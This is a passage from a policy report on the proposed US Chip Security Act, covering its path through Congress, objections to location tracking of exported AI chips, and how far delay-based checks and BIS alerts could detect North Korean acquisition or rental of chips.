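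The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In July, senior senators included it in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Jim Banks's office. Its passage was still uncertain because Senate Democrats had just blocked debate on the defence bill over its cost and the Iran war. The full House had passed its own defence bill by October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

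On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the three chip bills to the final defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law.

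### Objections to tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Nvidia now requires some customers to use tracking software, so it is hard to argue that tracking is impossible, though it may prove too easy for a state to evade.

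The delay-based method itself would be fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. At late-November black-market prices in China, that yearly sum would buy one to four B300 servers. Inspections would cost far more per site, and data centre staff would have to spend time explaining harmless failures.

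Another worry is that hackers could exploit the tracking system. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building back doors or kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. That is a good argument against a remote off switch, because an attacker who gained control of one could shut down hospitals or banks. A signed reply to a random number is much less dangerous, since it need not reveal a customer's data or let anyone control the chip. But it still adds software and a network connection, either of which could have flaws. Huizenga's text specifies that it does not direct the Secretary to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and it calls for a study of new vulnerabilities before any later improvements.

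Foreign customers may also dislike an American company or agency knowing where their chips are. Some might buy from other suppliers, though Huawei has few chips to spare. Supporters reply that tracking could make it easier to buy American chips. Huizenga's text asks the Commerce Secretary to recommend ways of loosening export controls for chips that carry a security mechanism, but it doesn't guarantee that the controls will be loosened. A data centre in Malaysia that now needs a licence for every order might accept tracking in exchange for faster approval.

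China is the most suspicious of chip tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. A year later Beijing condemned the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese customers are unlikely to believe American assurances about tracking, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to steer them towards Huawei. If they switch, Nvidia loses sales and the tracking system covers less of the world's compute. But the system's main purpose is to detect chips leaving places like Malaysia, and Beijing's objections do not prevent that.

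### What tracking would show about a North Korean purchase

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Such tags would help if North Korea had to bring the chips home, but it often wouldn't need to. The table assumes delay-based checks are working on new chips abroad.

| What North Korea does | What the checks would show |
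|---|---|
| Buys through a front company in Malaysia and moves the servers to North Korea | The chips stop replying, but their new location is unknown |
| Moves the servers to China and keeps them online | Replies too slow to confirm that the chips are in Malaysia |
| Leaves the servers in Malaysia and logs in remotely | Nothing unusual |
| Rents servers from a genuine cloud company | Nothing unusual |
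| Buys B300s that smugglers have already brought to Shenzhen | Nothing new, because those chips were already missing or untracked |
| Buys old A100s that nobody has updated | Nothing |
| Buys Huawei chips | Nothing |

Tracking would be most useful in the first case. Regular delay-based checks would have made the scheme alleged in the Supermicro case very hard to carry out, because thousands of non-working copies can't sign a reply. The defendants would have needed an excuse for every missing chip, starting soon after the servers should have gone online. Checks could also help settle whether the 50,000 chips that outsiders can't account for at Megaspeed are still in Southeast Asia.

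Tracking would leave a much bigger gap in the third and fourth cases. A server in Malaysia replies equally fast whether its user is a local hospital or a North Korean hacking unit. Under Huizenga's text, a chip that never leaves Malaysia has not gone to a destination of concern, even if someone in Pyongyang is using it. Only customer checks could reveal that user. Tracking would therefore be least effective against renting, which a sensible buyer would choose first.

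The Act's requirements would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would mostly be exempt until someone lawfully sold or moved them, and smugglers would not follow the rules. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have already moved far more chips than North Korea could afford. A software update could add tracking to some older chips, but only if their owners installed it.

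Hao Global smuggled chips out of the United States, and the Act would also leave a gap for similar schemes. It would not require tracking while chips were in an American warehouse, so smugglers could buy them there and export them untracked. Nvidia could close this gap by putting the same software on every chip it sells, wherever the customer is.

Tracking might still hurt North Korea by raising prices. If new chips became riskier to smuggle, Chinese buyers would compete for the untracked ones already on the black market. If the smuggling premium doubled, $100 million would buy half as many chips. That would set back a training project, but those chips could still run about 3,000 AI agents.

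### What would happen when a chip did not reply?

A missing reply usually has an innocent explanation. The chip may have broken, the data centre may have lost power, or a technician may have changed a firewall setting. If BIS tracked a million chips abroad and 1% of them failed to reply in a given month for harmless reasons, that would produce 10,000 alerts. If North Korea moved 250 chips in the same month, they would account for about one alert in 40.

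The pattern of lost contact would reveal more than the number of servers affected. If 31 servers belonging to one new company stopped responding in the same week, they would stand out from scattered faults across hundreds of data centres. A power cut could look the same for a day or two, but not for a month. Servers that never came online would be harder to judge, because the buyer could say the building isn't ready. BIS could set a deadline for the first reply, after which the owner would have to show an inspector the unopened boxes.

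It is unclear whether BIS would receive these alerts. The version of the Act that the House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, would require the final rules to make companies report chips that fail a check. Under Huizenga's June version, the rules "may" do so. Both allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the tracking mechanism first. Whether reporting is mandatory matters more for catching a hidden buyer than which tracking method is used, because a failed check doesn't help investigators unless someone reports it to them.

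Avellar and Grunewald recommend trying cheap checks before more expensive ones. The company could first explain the failure, then show the servers on video, and finally let an inspector in or send in a few chips. The two suggest using accredited private auditors for much of this work, but no accreditation system exists yet. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, more than twice its 2024 budget, but Avellar and Grunewald say BIS would still not have enough resources.

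If the servers really had gone, BIS could refuse the company's next licence application, and Nvidia could stop supplying it. Those penalties would be serious for a data centre with other customers, but not for a front company set up to make one purchase. Nobody could switch the chips off remotely. Investigators would have to look for them through shipping records, bank payments and informants. They might persuade the police in a third country to seize the servers, but they could not do that in North Korea.

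An alert could also come too late. If the company had a month to explain and BIS took two more months to arrange an inspection, 250 B300s with good networking would already be about halfway through training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. A larger project would be easier to disrupt, because North Korea would probably have to buy 750 servers in several shipments, and an alert about the first could stop the rest.
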